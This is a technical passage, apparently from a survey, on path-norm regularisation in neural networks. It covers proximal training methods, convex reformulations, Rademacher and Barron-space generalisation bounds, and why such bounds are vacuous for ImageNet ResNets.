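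A second experiment separates these effects, using 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images and networks with ten hidden layers and skip connections. Each unit passed on its positive and negative parts through separate weights. Only one part can be non-zero at a time, so Biswas could tighten the path norm by counting only the larger of the two weights.

| Weight normalisation | Penalty | Test accuracy | Relative training time |
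|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Squared weights | 83.5% | 1.10 |
| Euclidean | ℓ1 path norm | 85.9% | 1.35 |
| Euclidean | Tightened path norm | 86.4% | 1.25 |
| ℓ1 with shared norms | Tightened path norm | 85.9% | 1.00 |

The first three rows differ only in the penalty, and the path norm gains 2.4 points, or 2.9 when tightened. Biswas expected gradient descent on the full penalty to be difficult at this depth, but it was not. The shared norms mainly save time. Biswas lists the lack of convolutional networks as a limitation.

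Automatic differentiation still leaves small non-zero weights. On a dataset of particle collisions, Biswas gradually switched to a projection that sets small weights to zero, during the last 1,000 of 5,000 training steps. This removed about 82% of the weights, and the test loss fell slightly, from 0.616 to 0.614.

The deepest image classifiers tested with a path norm in this way seem to be older. Biswas credits Ravi and colleagues (2019) with strong and stable results from the ℓ2 path norm in deep residual networks. They used a conditional gradient method, which limits the norm instead of adding a penalty. The 2020 paper on the proximal step cites the same work as reporting problems in optimising with the path norm.

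### The same idea for weight decay

*PathProx* applies a proximal step to the rewritten form of weight decay, which sums ‖w‖₂ · ‖v‖₂, the product of the norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, over all units. It keeps each unit's incoming weight vector at length 1, so the penalty on the unit is λ times the length of its outgoing vector. After each gradient step, it shortens the outgoing vector by ηλ or, if the vector is shorter than ηλ, sets it to zero and so switches off the whole unit.

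| Data and network | Accuracy with weight decay | Accuracy with PathProx | Units still active with PathProx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNIST digits, fully connected | 90.87% | 91.46% | 99.9% |
| All of MNIST, fully connected | 98.29% | 98.21% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 90.41% | 90.79% | 48% |
| SVHN, VGG19 | 94.68% | 95.51% | 44% |

The gains in accuracy are small. More usefully, the convolutional VGG19 networks lost about half their units, whereas weight decay left every unit active in all four cases. Plain SGD on the rewritten penalty was no faster than SGD on the squared weights, so the faster convergence came from the proximal step.

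### An equivalent convex problem

A proximal method can still end at a poor local solution, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. *Path Regularization* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) shows that for some networks a path penalty allows an exact convex reformulation, in which every local minimum is global. The paper studies parallel networks, which run several ReLU sub-networks on the same input and add their outputs. The penalty is the sum of the sub-networks' ℓ2 path norms. Rescaling the weights moves the penalty onto the last layer, where it becomes a sum of Euclidean norms with one term per sub-network, so it can remove entire sub-networks.

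The reformulation relies on the training set being finite. Each hidden ReLU is on for some examples and off for the rest, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Once we fix the patterns, the output is linear in products of the weights. Ergen and Pilanci give each combination of patterns its own block of variables, add linear constraints that keep the variables consistent with the patterns, and penalise the norm of each block. A formula then turns the best solution back into network weights.

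The drawback is the number of patterns. For two hidden layers with m₁ and m₂ units, the bound on the running time includes the factor n^(3(m₁+1)r), where n is the number of examples and r is the rank of the data (the number of independent directions in the inputs). With 100 examples, rank 2 and m₁ = 2, this factor alone is 100¹⁸ = 10³⁶. The running time is polynomial in n for fixed rank and layer sizes, but exponential when the data have full rank.

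Ergen and Pilanci therefore also propose replacing the data with a low-rank approximation. The objective then exceeds the optimum by a factor of at most

(1 + √(m₁m₂) · R · σ/λ)²,

where R limits the slope of the loss and σ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards. With ten units in each hidden layer, R = 1 and σ = λ = 0.1, the factor is 121. The guarantee is good only if the discarded directions are tiny compared with the penalty, and the hidden width stays in the exponent. One check in the paper uses 15 training examples. The result explains the structure of the penalised problem, but it does not offer a practical way to train large networks.

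### Convex but hard to learn

Neyshabur and colleagues had already given a reason not to expect much more in their 2015 paper. With unlimited width, capping the ℓ1 path norm gives a convex class of functions, but learning that class can still be hard.

The hardness proof uses intersections of half-spaces, which are regions bounded by several flat surfaces. A network with one hidden layer can represent such a region with one ReLU per surface. Each ReLU measures how far a point lies on the wrong side of its surface, so the sum of their outputs is zero exactly when the point is inside the region.

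Cryptographers generally assume that a certain problem about finding short vectors in lattices is hard, and if it is, learning these regions is hard too. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every function of D inputs of ±1 whose ℓ1 path norm is at most D^(1+ε), for any ε > 0. This holds even if the algorithm can output functions outside this class. Efficient learning might still be possible when the norm grows more slowly than D.

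The two results are compatible because the convex problem is tractable when the rank of the data is small and fixed, whereas the hardness result applies when the number of inputs can grow. Neither implies that gradient descent will fail on a particular real dataset, since the hard cases are constructed for the proof.

### Penalising only independent paths

Zheng and colleagues object to the path norm itself. Many path products can be computed from others, so a norm that counts them all includes redundant terms, whose share grows with the size of the network. Their basis-path norm uses only the basis paths of G-SGD.

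In the small network with a second output, for example, one path product equals 4 · 1/2, so it would become huge if the product in the denominator were close to zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore define their norm as the largest of |log|p|| over the paths that appear in denominators and |p| over the other basis paths.

With their standard basis, which follows the order of the units, the norm of this network is 4. If we list the two inputs in the opposite order, the norm is 3, although the function is the same. The logarithm also pushes some products towards 1 instead of 0, so a network whose outputs are all close to zero has a large norm. The ordinary path norm has neither problem.

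The training penalty is simpler than the norm. It uses squares instead of the maximum, and it omits the gradient for the skeleton weights because that gradient took a lot of computation and the denominator products barely changed. The penalty shrinks each non-skeleton weight in proportion to its size times the squared product of the other weights on its only basis path. This is close to weight decay with a separate rate for each weight.

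They tested it on the 34-layer CIFAR-10 networks from the G-SGD experiments, averaging test errors over five runs:

| Training method | Without skip connections | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 7.76% | 7.13% |
| SGD with weight decay | 6.34% | 5.71% |
| SGD with basis-path penalty | 5.99% | 5.62% |
| G-SGD with basis-path penalty | 5.73% | 5.36% |

Zheng and colleagues report improvements of nearly 1.8 and 1.5 points over SGD with no penalty, and the gains over weight decay are 0.35 and 0.09 points. The optimiser is also different in the last row of the table, which has no row for G-SGD with weight decay. The penalty also did better than the other regularisers on a film-recommendation task with a million ratings.

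### Tests since 2025

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have added an explicit path-norm penalty to the loss of a large modern network. Most recent work is theoretical. For example, Yu's *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies squared error plus λ times the ℓ1 path norm for networks with one hidden layer.

*Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments on two synthetic datasets with exponents of 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Exponents below 1 push small terms towards zero more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does, so they favour fewer units. A proximal method produced much sparser networks than Adam, with or without weight decay, and did so much earlier in training. With an exponent of 0.4, it recovered the sparsest possible network on the dataset with one input variable. These datasets are too simple to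 show whether the extra sparsity would help with images or text.

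## Bounding the test error of a deep network with its path norm

A path-norm penalty is easier to justify if a small path norm guarantees a small generalisation gap. One can prove such a guarantee by capping the path norm at φ and bounding the Rademacher complexity R of the set of networks under the cap. A standard theorem then limits the gap to about 2LR, plus a small term that allows for an unrepresentative training sample. L is the most the loss can change when the network's output changes by 1.

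Bounds based directly on the path norm shrink like 1/√m as the number of examples m grows, so four times as much data halves them whatever the number of inputs. The ℓ1 path norm also limits how fast the output can change with the input, so general bounds for functions with a limited rate of change apply too. But with D inputs, those bounds shrink only like m^(−1/D). With ten inputs, halving them takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, and networks that process images have thousands of inputs.

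### The 2015 bound

In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that networks of depth d with one output and an ℓ1 path norm of at most φ satisfy

R ≤ √( 4^(d−1) · φ² · 4 log(2D) · B² / m ),

where B is the largest absolute value of any input number. The number of hidden units does not appear, and the connections need not form layers.

For networks like the small one from earlier sections, with φ = 10, d = 2, D = 2 and B = 1, the bound on R is 0.47 for 10,000 examples. Each added layer doubles the bound, so at depth ten, with everything else the same, it is 256 times larger, about 120, which is too large to be useful.

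### Where each factor of 2 enters

The proof works backwards from the output. We first rescale the network so that the absolute values of every hidden unit's incoming weights sum to 1. The absolute values of the output unit's incoming weights then sum to at most φ. Next we draw a random sign for each example and look for the network whose outputs agree best with the signs.

The output is a weighted sum of hidden units with total weight at most φ. Its correlation with the signs is largest when all the weight is on the single hidden unit that correlates best with them. The maximum is already taken over every possible hidden unit, so the bound does not grow with the network's width.

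That leaves one hidden unit, which applies a ReLU to the output of a network with one layer fewer. Removing the ReLU introduces the factor of 2. The unit's outgoing weight can be positive or negative, so we need to bound how well the unit can match the signs and how well it can match their opposites. For linear functions, one bound would cover both cases, because the class contains the negative of each function. But the negative of a ReLU's output is not the output of any ReLU, so the proof bounds the two cases separately and adds the bounds.

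Each of the d − 1 ReLU layers contributes this factor of 2, which gives 2^(d−1), or 4^(d−1) under the square root. At the bottom is a linear function whose absolute weights sum to at most 1. Copying one input or its negative is optimal, so there are only 2D candidates, and the largest of their 2D random sums gives the factor with log(2D).

Activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z) avoid the doubling, because one case covers both. For these activations, Neyshabur and colleagues prove a bound without the factor 4^(d−1). One such activation rises linearly from −1 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, but it is not homogeneous, so the path norm is no longer invariant to rescaling.

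They also show that the doubling is not just the result of a careless proof. Consider two functions whose values on three data points are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Half the difference between the functions is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which a ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). No mixture of the original functions has these values, and adding it raises the Rademacher complexity by a twelfth. This is much less than doubling, but any proof that compares the complexity of one layer with that of the next has to allow for some growth, which compounds over the layers.

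### Why the ℓ2 path norm also needs a limit on width

The step that removed the dependence on width relies on the ℓ1 norm. If we cap the sum of the squared weights at 1 instead, and H hidden units correlate equally well with the signs, spreading the weight evenly gives each unit a weight of 1/√H. Together they contribute √H times as much as one unit with weight 1. In the 2015 proof, this multiplies the bound by √H at every hidden layer.

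Neyshabur and colleagues prove that this dependence on width is real by building a network that memorises arbitrary labels and then shrinking its norm by copying units. With ten inputs that are each +1 or −1, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and each pattern gets its own hidden unit. The unit's weights match the signs of its pattern and its bias is −9, so it outputs 10 − 9 = 1 for that pattern and zero for all others. Setting each unit's outgoing weight to its pattern's label, +1 or −1, lets the network reproduce any set of labels.

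The ℓ1 path norm of this network is 1,024 · 19 = 19,456, and its ℓ2 path norm is √(1,024 · 91) ≈ 305. Copying every hidden unit and averaging the copies leaves the function and the ℓ1 path norm unchanged, as before, but making a million copies of each unit divides the ℓ2 path norm by 1,000, to about 0.31. A cap of 1 on the ℓ2 path norm therefore allows every possible labelling once the network is wide enough, so it cannot guarantee anything about new data.

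In the general theorem, a network with d layers repeats the averaging d − 2 times, which reduces the norm by a factor of H^((d−2)/2). Neyshabur and colleagues treat two-layer networks as an exception, based on an earlier result for an infinite hidden layer whose units are fixed in advance. When training can choose the hidden units, the copies above prevent the ℓ2 path norm from bounding the test error even with one hidden layer. They do not have this effect on the mixed norm that matches weight decay in two-layer networks.

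### From an exponential in depth to a square root

Neyshabur and colleagues asked in 2015 whether the factor 4^(d−1) was avoidable for ReLUs. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir answered this question in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). They still remove one layer at a time and incur a factor of 2 for each, but they first put the quantity inside an exponential.

Let S be the sum, over the examples, of the random sign times the network's output. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest S, divided by m. For any λ > 0,

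E[max S] ≤ (1/λ) · log E[max exp(λS)].

Removing a layer now doubles the expectation inside the logarithm. After d layers the factor there is 2^d, and its logarithm is only d log 2. The linear functions at the bottom contribute log(2D) and a term that grows with λ, so altogether

E[max S] ≤ (d log 2 + log 2D)/λ + λφ²B²m/2.

A large λ makes the first term small and the second large. With the best choice of λ, dividing by m gives

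R ≤ φB · √( 2(d log 2 + log 2D) / m ).

Golowich and colleagues proved this kind of bound with the product of ℓ1 layer norms in place of φ. That product can be far larger than the path norm. In *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, Barron and Klusowski (2019) replaced the product with the path norm. They showed that we can rewrite any ReLU network so that the absolute values of the weights into each unit, including the output, sum to 1, if we multiply the inputs by the path norm.

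This is the normalising algorithm from the section on computation with one more step, which divides the output weights by the path norm and multiplies the inputs by it. In the small network, the incoming weights of A are then 1/3 and 2/3, the output weights go from 6 and −4 to 0.6 and −0.4, and the inputs become ten times larger. All the layer norms are 1, so the path norm of 10 is the only number that enters the bound.

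The table compares the two results for an image of 3,072 numbers. Multiplying each entry by φB/√m gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

| Depth | 2015 bound | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 47 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3,024 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 |

Barron and Klusowski also proved that the path norm is a valid penalty for regression. With a suitable coefficient, the penalised network has an error guarantee of the same form, even if the path norm that the target function requires is not known in advance.

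A bound on the test error may not need to depend on depth. Golowich and colleagues point out that a chain with one unit in every hidden layer computes only what a single ReLU can compute, however long it is. They derive a depth-independent bound for networks with a cap on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This bound shrinks more slowly, at about m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2), and requires that the layers' spectral norms are not too small. Gonon and colleagues object to this requirement because a network with tiny weights can compute the zero function, whose generalisation gap is zero.

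Removing 2^d from the formula does not remove the exponential from practice, because the path norm itself can grow exponentially with depth.

### A bound from sampling paths

Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues (2019) give a different proof in *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling*. It shows that a network with a small path norm is close to a network with few weights, which explains why a small path norm might indicate a simple function.

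We draw paths at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of their products. In the small network, the four products are 2, 4, −3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. There is no need to list the paths. We can start at the output of the rewritten network and choose A with probability 0.6, then the second input with probability 2/3, which gives 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.4 for that path. After M draws, we build a network from the frequencies with which the connections occurred. It has at most dM non-zero weights, and its typical error is at most

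φ · ζ · d / √M.

The factor ζ measures how widely the paths spread over the hidden units. It is 1 if all paths pass through the same unit in each layer, and at most about the average square root of the layer widths if they spread evenly. For a network with hidden layers of 600, 400 and 200 units, ζ lies between 1 and 14.9.

The number of different networks that M draws can produce does not depend on the hidden widths, because relabelling the units changes nothing. Counting these networks gives a bound on the gap for classification with several classes. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

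φ · ζ · d · √(d + log D) / (γ√m),

where γ is a margin. The dependence on depth is d^(3/2), and width can return through ζ, so this is weaker than the square-root bound. Theisen and colleagues ask whether a peeling argument could remove ζ.

They also ran the sampling on four-layer networks that had fitted their training data perfectly. With a million draws, the sampled network correctly classified all the training images for MNIST, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The original networks scored about 98%, 60% and 10% on test images. Test accuracy falls in the same order as the sampled network's training accuracy, as the theory predicts, but three networks on three problems are weak evidence.

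### Skip connections, pooling and several classes

All these bounds leave out some part of a modern image classifier. Gonon and colleagues proved one that covers biases, skip connections, average-pooling, max-pooling and any number of outputs. If the ℓ1 path norm is at most φ, the expected gap is at most

The bound is (4B/√m) · C · L · φ, where C² = d · log((3 + 2P)K) + log( D · k · (3 + 2P)/(1 + P) ).

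Here k is the number of outputs, K is the largest max-pooling window and P is the number of different kinds of max-pooling, where units that pick the second-largest input count as a separate kind. Without max-pooling, P = 0, K = 1 and C = √(d log 3 + log(3Dk)). If the network has biases, D increases by 1.

The proof uses the same exponential argument, with three changes. A network with skip connections has no clear layers to remove, so Gonon and colleagues remove groups of units, working back from the outputs. They treat ReLU, pooling and averaging units separately, which changes the 2 inside the logarithm to 3 + 2P. Since a bound on the path norm does not bound any single weight, they first rescale every unit so that its incoming weights sum to 1.

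We have to fix the cap φ before seeing the data, but in practice people set it to the path norm of the network they trained. The standard justification is to prove the bound for caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at once, which at most doubles φ and adds a small term.

The bound applies directly to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. This vector has length at most √2, so L = √2.

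The error rate needs another step, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a score changes slightly, and no finite L can cover a jump. The remedy is to replace the jump with a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to some γ > 0. The margin changes by at most 2 when the scores move by 1, so the ramp has L = 2/γ. This gives

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (8B/√m) · C · φ/γ.

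A larger γ lowers the last term but raises the share of examples that have a margin below γ. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the margins and the path norm by 10, so the best achievable bound stays the same, as it should.

### The numbers for ResNet-18

Gonon and colleagues evaluated the bound on ResNets trained on ImageNet, with 1,268,355 training images, 150,528 numbers per image and 1,000 classes. The largest input number is B ≈ 2.64. For ResNet-18, d = 18, K = 9 and P = 1, so C ≈ 9.4 and the factor before the path norm, without the loss, is

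4 · 2.64 · 9.4 / √1,268,355 ≈ 0.088.

With √2 for cross-entropy, it is 0.12. These networks typically have a training loss between 1 and 2, so the bound is informative only if it is around 1, which requires a path norm of roughly 10 or less.

The ℓ1 path norm of the pretrained ResNet-18 is 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the bound on the gap is about 1.6 × 10²⁹. Reducing the bound to 1 at the same path norm would take about 3 × 10⁶⁴ images.

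Using a margin γ does not help either. At γ = 30 the second term is still about 8 × 10²⁷, and a larger γ makes the first term close to 1 because almost no training image has a margin above 30.

| Network | Factor before the path norm | ℓ1 path norm | ℓ2 path norm | ℓ4 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-34 | 0.11 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
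| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-101 | 0.19 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-152 | 0.23 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The factor in the first column is only 0.23 even for 152 layers, and a sharper treatment of max-pooling reduces it to 0.13. The bound is large almost entirely because of the path norm. A path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ over 18 layers corresponds to an average factor of about 47 per layer, whereas a path norm of 10 would need an average of 1.14.

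The ℓ2 values look much more promising, but the copying argument rules out a guarantee that uses them without the width. Even if we put 250 into the formula for ResNet-18 without any justification, the result would be about 31, which is still vacuous. The ℓ4 value would give a gap below one in a million, which no one observes for these networks, so a small value is not useful without a theorem that justifies using it. The jump between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 may also be partly due to training, because the pretrained weights of the three deepest networks come from a newer recipe.

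### Pruning

Gonon and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 to test whether a trained network with a smaller path norm could still perform well. In each round they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in every convolutional layer and the smallest 10% in the last layer. They then reset the surviving weights to their values after the fifth epoch of the original training and trained again for 85 epochs.

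After 19 rounds, the convolutional layers had about 1.4% of their weights left, and the ℓ1 path norm had fallen from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷. Test accuracy was higher than the full network's for the first 11 rounds. After 19 rounds it was lower, but still far better than guessing.

The path norm falls quickly because removing any one weight on a path removes the whole path. If we removed 20% of the weights in each of 18 layers at random, only 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 1.8% of the 18-weight paths would survive a round, a drop of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The path norm actually fell by between half an order and one order of magnitude per round, presumably because pruning removes the smallest weights and leaves the heaviest paths.

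Even after an improvement of thirteen orders of magnitude, the bound for the pruned network is about 10¹⁶, and this result comes from a single run. It does show that networks with far smaller path norms can perform well. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether training with a path-norm penalty could make the bound informative. They also trained ResNet-18 on subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, and found no clear relationship between the path norm and the amount of data.

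### Why the bound is so loose

The bound allows for the worst case, in which every path is active and no two paths cancel. In the small network, the output is −x₁ + 5x₂ when both hidden units are on, so if each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1 · (1 + 5) = 0.6. When only A is on, the output is 2x₁ + 4x₂ and the limit is again 0.6. When only B is on, the limit is 0.4. The path norm gives a limit of 1.0 because it adds the absolute values of the path products. For the first input, the products 2 and −3 contribute 5, although they sum to −1 when both units are on and only one of them applies when only one unit is on.

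A factor of 10/6 is harmless, but in a deep network many more paths can be switched off or cancel each other, and each layer adds to the overestimate. Gonon and colleagues suggest a bound that depends on the network's average slope over the inputs it receives, with each region weighted by its probability. Such a bound would address the main cause of the overestimate, but they do not prove one.

Their other suggestions are easier to assess. Correcting for the inactive paths through max-pooling could lower the bound for a ResNet by a factor of up to nine, which would leave 28 of the 29 excess orders of magnitude. A proof could also account for the weights that convolutions share between positions, but nobody has shown how much this would tighten a path-norm bound. Guarantees based on the ℓ2 or ℓ4 norm would have to include the width in some form. Counting only independent paths, as in the basis-path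 norm of Zheng and colleagues, has not helped so far, because their bound grows exponentially with depth and requires some path products not to be too small.

### Results since 2025

The dependence on depth and width has hardly changed since 2019. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still derives its width-free bound from the 2017 exponential argument, and the bound has the same form, √(d + log D) times a norm divided by √m. No path-norm bound from 2025 or 2026 seems to come close to an informative value for a network like ResNet-18.

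In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) make progress on whether the bound must depend on depth. They study the functions that networks of a given depth and any width can compute with a norm of at most 1. For ReLUs, the norm of a function is the smallest path norm of any network that computes it. They prove that with a single input variable, extra depth enlarges this set of functions by at most a fixed factor, however many layers we add. The bound for one hidden layer then holds at every depth up to a constant, without the √d. With several input variables, their bounds still grow with depth, though only mildly in many cases.

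The same result limits what deep networks can represent with a small path norm. A zigzag with N teeth and slopes of ±1 changes slope about 2N times. To represent it, a network with one hidden layer needs a path norm that grows in proportion to N, and by the new theorem so does a network of any depth. Deep networks can represent the zigzag with few units, a standard argument for depth, but only by letting the scale grow from layer to layer. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that this advantage disappears when we measure complexity with the path norm.

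The path norm can also be extended to GELU and SiLU, which are not homogeneous. The extended norm penalises each unit for the scale at which it uses the activation. The resulting class is equivalent to the ReLU class up to constants that depend on depth.

For two-layer networks, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the path norm of the weights with the path norm of their change from initialisation, which can be much smaller. Rouchouse and colleagues work on PAC-Bayes bounds instead.

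Yu bounds the error of deep networks trained with the mixed path norm as a penalty, including the error from approximating the true function with a finite network. The part of the bound due to limited data is the smaller of two terms. One is proportional to the number of weights and shrinks like (log n)/n with n examples. The other does not depend on width and shrinks roughly like 1/√n. As a network gets wider, the approximation error falls, while the part due to limited data rises until the first term exceeds the second, then stays constant.

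Yu also proves lower bounds, which show that the error itself can fall, rise and fall again as the width grows, a pattern known as double descent. In Yu's setting, the penalty causes the rise, whereas the usual explanation is that the network fits noise. For narrow networks, the proof requires a penalty that strengthens with width, and this shrinks the function too much. The peak therefore depends on choosing λ as the theory prescribes, and may not appear if λ is tuned on held-out data. Yu does not claim that this mechanism explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty.

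## How fast penalised two-layer networks learn as data grows

The bounds in the previous section depend on the path norm of the trained network, so we can evaluate them only after training, and for real networks they are enormous. For networks with one hidden layer, we can state a guarantee before training starts. It bounds the error of a network trained with a path-norm penalty in terms of the network's width, the number of examples and the size of the target, which is the function that produced the labels. The size of the target is also a path norm, but it depends only on the function, not on any particular set of weights.

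### From a norm on weights to a norm on functions

Suppose we add two hidden units to the small network, each with incoming weights 1 and 1, one with outgoing weight 5 and the other with −5. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the function stays the same, but the ℓ1 path norm rises from 10 to 30. To get a number that depends only on the function, we take the smallest path norm among networks of any width that compute it.

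For the small network, this function norm is 10. The network's function has two creases, where its slope jumps, along the lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and 3x₁ − x₂ = 0. Only units that switch on at a crease can produce it, and the size of the jump determines how much weight they need. In any network that computes the function on the whole plane, the units at the first crease add at least 6 to the path norm and those at the second add at least 4.

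Some functions need infinitely many units. For an input x between 0 and 1,

x² = ∫₀¹ 2 max(x − t, 0) dt.

This is a network with one hidden unit for every t between 0 and 1, each with an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of −t. Its path norm is also an integral, ∫₀¹ 2(1 + t) dt = 3. A finite network cannot compute x² exactly, because the network's graph consists of finitely many straight pieces.

The mathematician Weinan E and several co-authors developed much of the theory of such functions. E, Ma and Wu introduced the name Barron space for functions with a finite norm of this kind in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018). The name honours Andrew Barron, who proved in 1993 that H hidden units can approximate certain smooth functions with an error that shrinks like 1/√H, however many inputs there are. Other authors take all mixtures of single hidden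 units of limited size, together with the limits of those mixtures, and call the result a variation space. Li, Liu and Shi show in *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* that the two spaces are the same.

### Functions inside and outside the space

For functions of a single input between 0 and 1, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) prove in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* that the function norm equals |f(0)| + |f′(0)| plus the total change in slope, up to a constant factor. A function is therefore in the space if its total change in slope is finite.

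With several inputs, the space contains every individual ReLU and also smoother functions such as the distance from the origin. This distance is a constant times the average of ReLUs pointing in all directions. If we measure incoming weights by their Euclidean length, the norm of the distance function grows in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs.

The distance to the surface of a sphere is outside the space because it has a crease along the sphere. A ReLU's crease is flat, and E and Wojtowytsch prove that even mixtures of infinitely many ReLUs cannot have a crease along a curved surface. The maximum of three inputs is also outside the space. Its creases are flat, but each one stops where the third input becomes the largest, whereas a ReLU's crease extends indefinitely. The maximum of two inputs is in the space because it equals x₁ + max(x₂ − x₁, 0).

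Wide enough two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, including those outside the space. But for functions outside the space, the path norms must grow without limit as the approximation improves. E and Wojtowytsch show that if a sequence of networks has bounded path norms, any function it approaches is in the space.

### The guarantee

E and colleagues consider a target f* with values between 0 and 1 and D inputs between −1 and 1. They train a network with H hidden units on n examples by minimising

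½ · (mean squared error) + λ · (ℓ1 path norm),

and clip the network's outputs to lie between 0 and 1. Let ν be the function norm of the target, or 1 if that is larger. If λ is at least λₙ = 4√(2 log(2D)/n), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of the minimiser on new inputs is at most a constant times

ν²/H + λν + (ν + √log(n/δ))/√n.

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as the network gets wider. The other terms make up the estimation error, which falls with more data if we set λ = λₙ.

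The proof first shows that some network with H hidden units has both a small error and a small path norm. We write the target as an average of infinitely many hidden units and draw H of them at random. On average, the sampled network has a squared error of at most ν²/H and a path norm of at most ν. The error therefore exceeds 3ν²/H with probability at most 1/3, and the path norm exceeds 2ν with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities sum to less than 1, so at least one network stays within both bounds.

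The Rademacher bound for two-layer networks then connects training and test loss. It limits the gap for a network with path norm N to about λₙ(N + 1), so the penalty is large enough to cover the gap. The test loss of the trained network is therefore at most about its penalised training loss. This is no higher than that of the sampled network, because training found the minimum. With λ = λₙ and without the smaller terms, the result is

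squared error ≤ 3ν²/H + 4λₙ(2ν + 1).

The table applies this formula to images of 784 pixels and a target with ν = 2.

| Training examples | Estimation term | Total for 100 hidden units | Total for 10,000 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| 6 million | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.126 |
| 600 million | 0.0125 | 0.133 | 0.0137 |

The guarantee is useless for 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST, because always answering ½ already gives a squared error of at most 0.25. It does establish the rate at which the estimation term shrinks. A hundred times more data divides the term by ten, even for the wider network, which has 7.85 million weights. Doubling the number of pixels raises it by less than 5%.

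The target's norm matters much more. Bringing the estimation term down to 0.1 takes about 9.4 million examples for ν = 2 and about 166 million for ν = 10. Nobody knows the norm of a function that labels photographs, and it could be very large. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) shows that for some functions whose output never changes faster than their input, the norm needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows almost as fast as ε^(−(D−2)/2), whatever the depth of the network. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that expression is about 10,000. The guarantee avoids an exponential dependence on the number of inputs only by assuming that the target has a small norm.

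Noise in the labels adds only logarithmic factors if large errors are rare enough. The guarantee for classification is weaker. Its bound on the excess error rate falls like n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. E and colleagues think a more careful analysis could improve this bound.

### Why training the hidden layer helps

A simpler method draws the hidden units at random and trains only the output weights, usually with a penalty on their squares. With infinitely many units, this is a kernel method. Its error also falls like 1/√n, but the constant is the size of the output weights needed to build the target from the fixed units, which can be much larger than ν.

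The extreme case is a target that is a single ReLU. Its function norm is 1, but its norm for the kernel method is infinite, because a mixture of randomly drawn units has to pile all its weight on one direction. E and colleagues trained both methods on this target and estimated the exponent β for which the error falls like n^(−β):

| Number of inputs | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
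| Kernel method | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 inputs, halving the error takes about twice as much data for the network and about 140 times as much for the kernel method. The network's error falls faster than the guaranteed exponent of 0.5 implies because the guarantee covers every target in the space, and a single ReLU is an especially easy target.

### The best possible rate

If the number of inputs and the limit on the target's norm are both fixed, a rate slightly faster than 1/√n is possible. Li and colleagues prove this for powers of the ReLU, max(z, 0)^s, where s = 1 is the ordinary ReLU and larger s gives smoother functions. Multiplying the incoming weights by c multiplies the output by c^s, so they raise the size of the incoming weights to the power s in the path norm. For networks trained with this penalty, the squared error falls like n^(−β) up to a logarithmic factor, with

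β = (D + 2s + 1)/(2D + 2s + 1).

| Number of inputs | ReLU (s = 1) | Squared ReLU (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate over the whole class by more than a logarithmic factor. Yang and Zhou had obtained the same exponent in 2024 for the ordinary ReLU with the mixed path norm, which is equivalent to weight decay in two-layer networks. The improvement over an exponent of 0.5 nearly disappears when there are many inputs, so the simpler guarantee is nearly as good for images.

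Yu studies the same question for wide networks of any depth and finds that the rate of roughly 1/√n cannot be improved uniformly over targets of every size. The faster rates above do not contradict this, since they apply when the limit on the norm is fixed.
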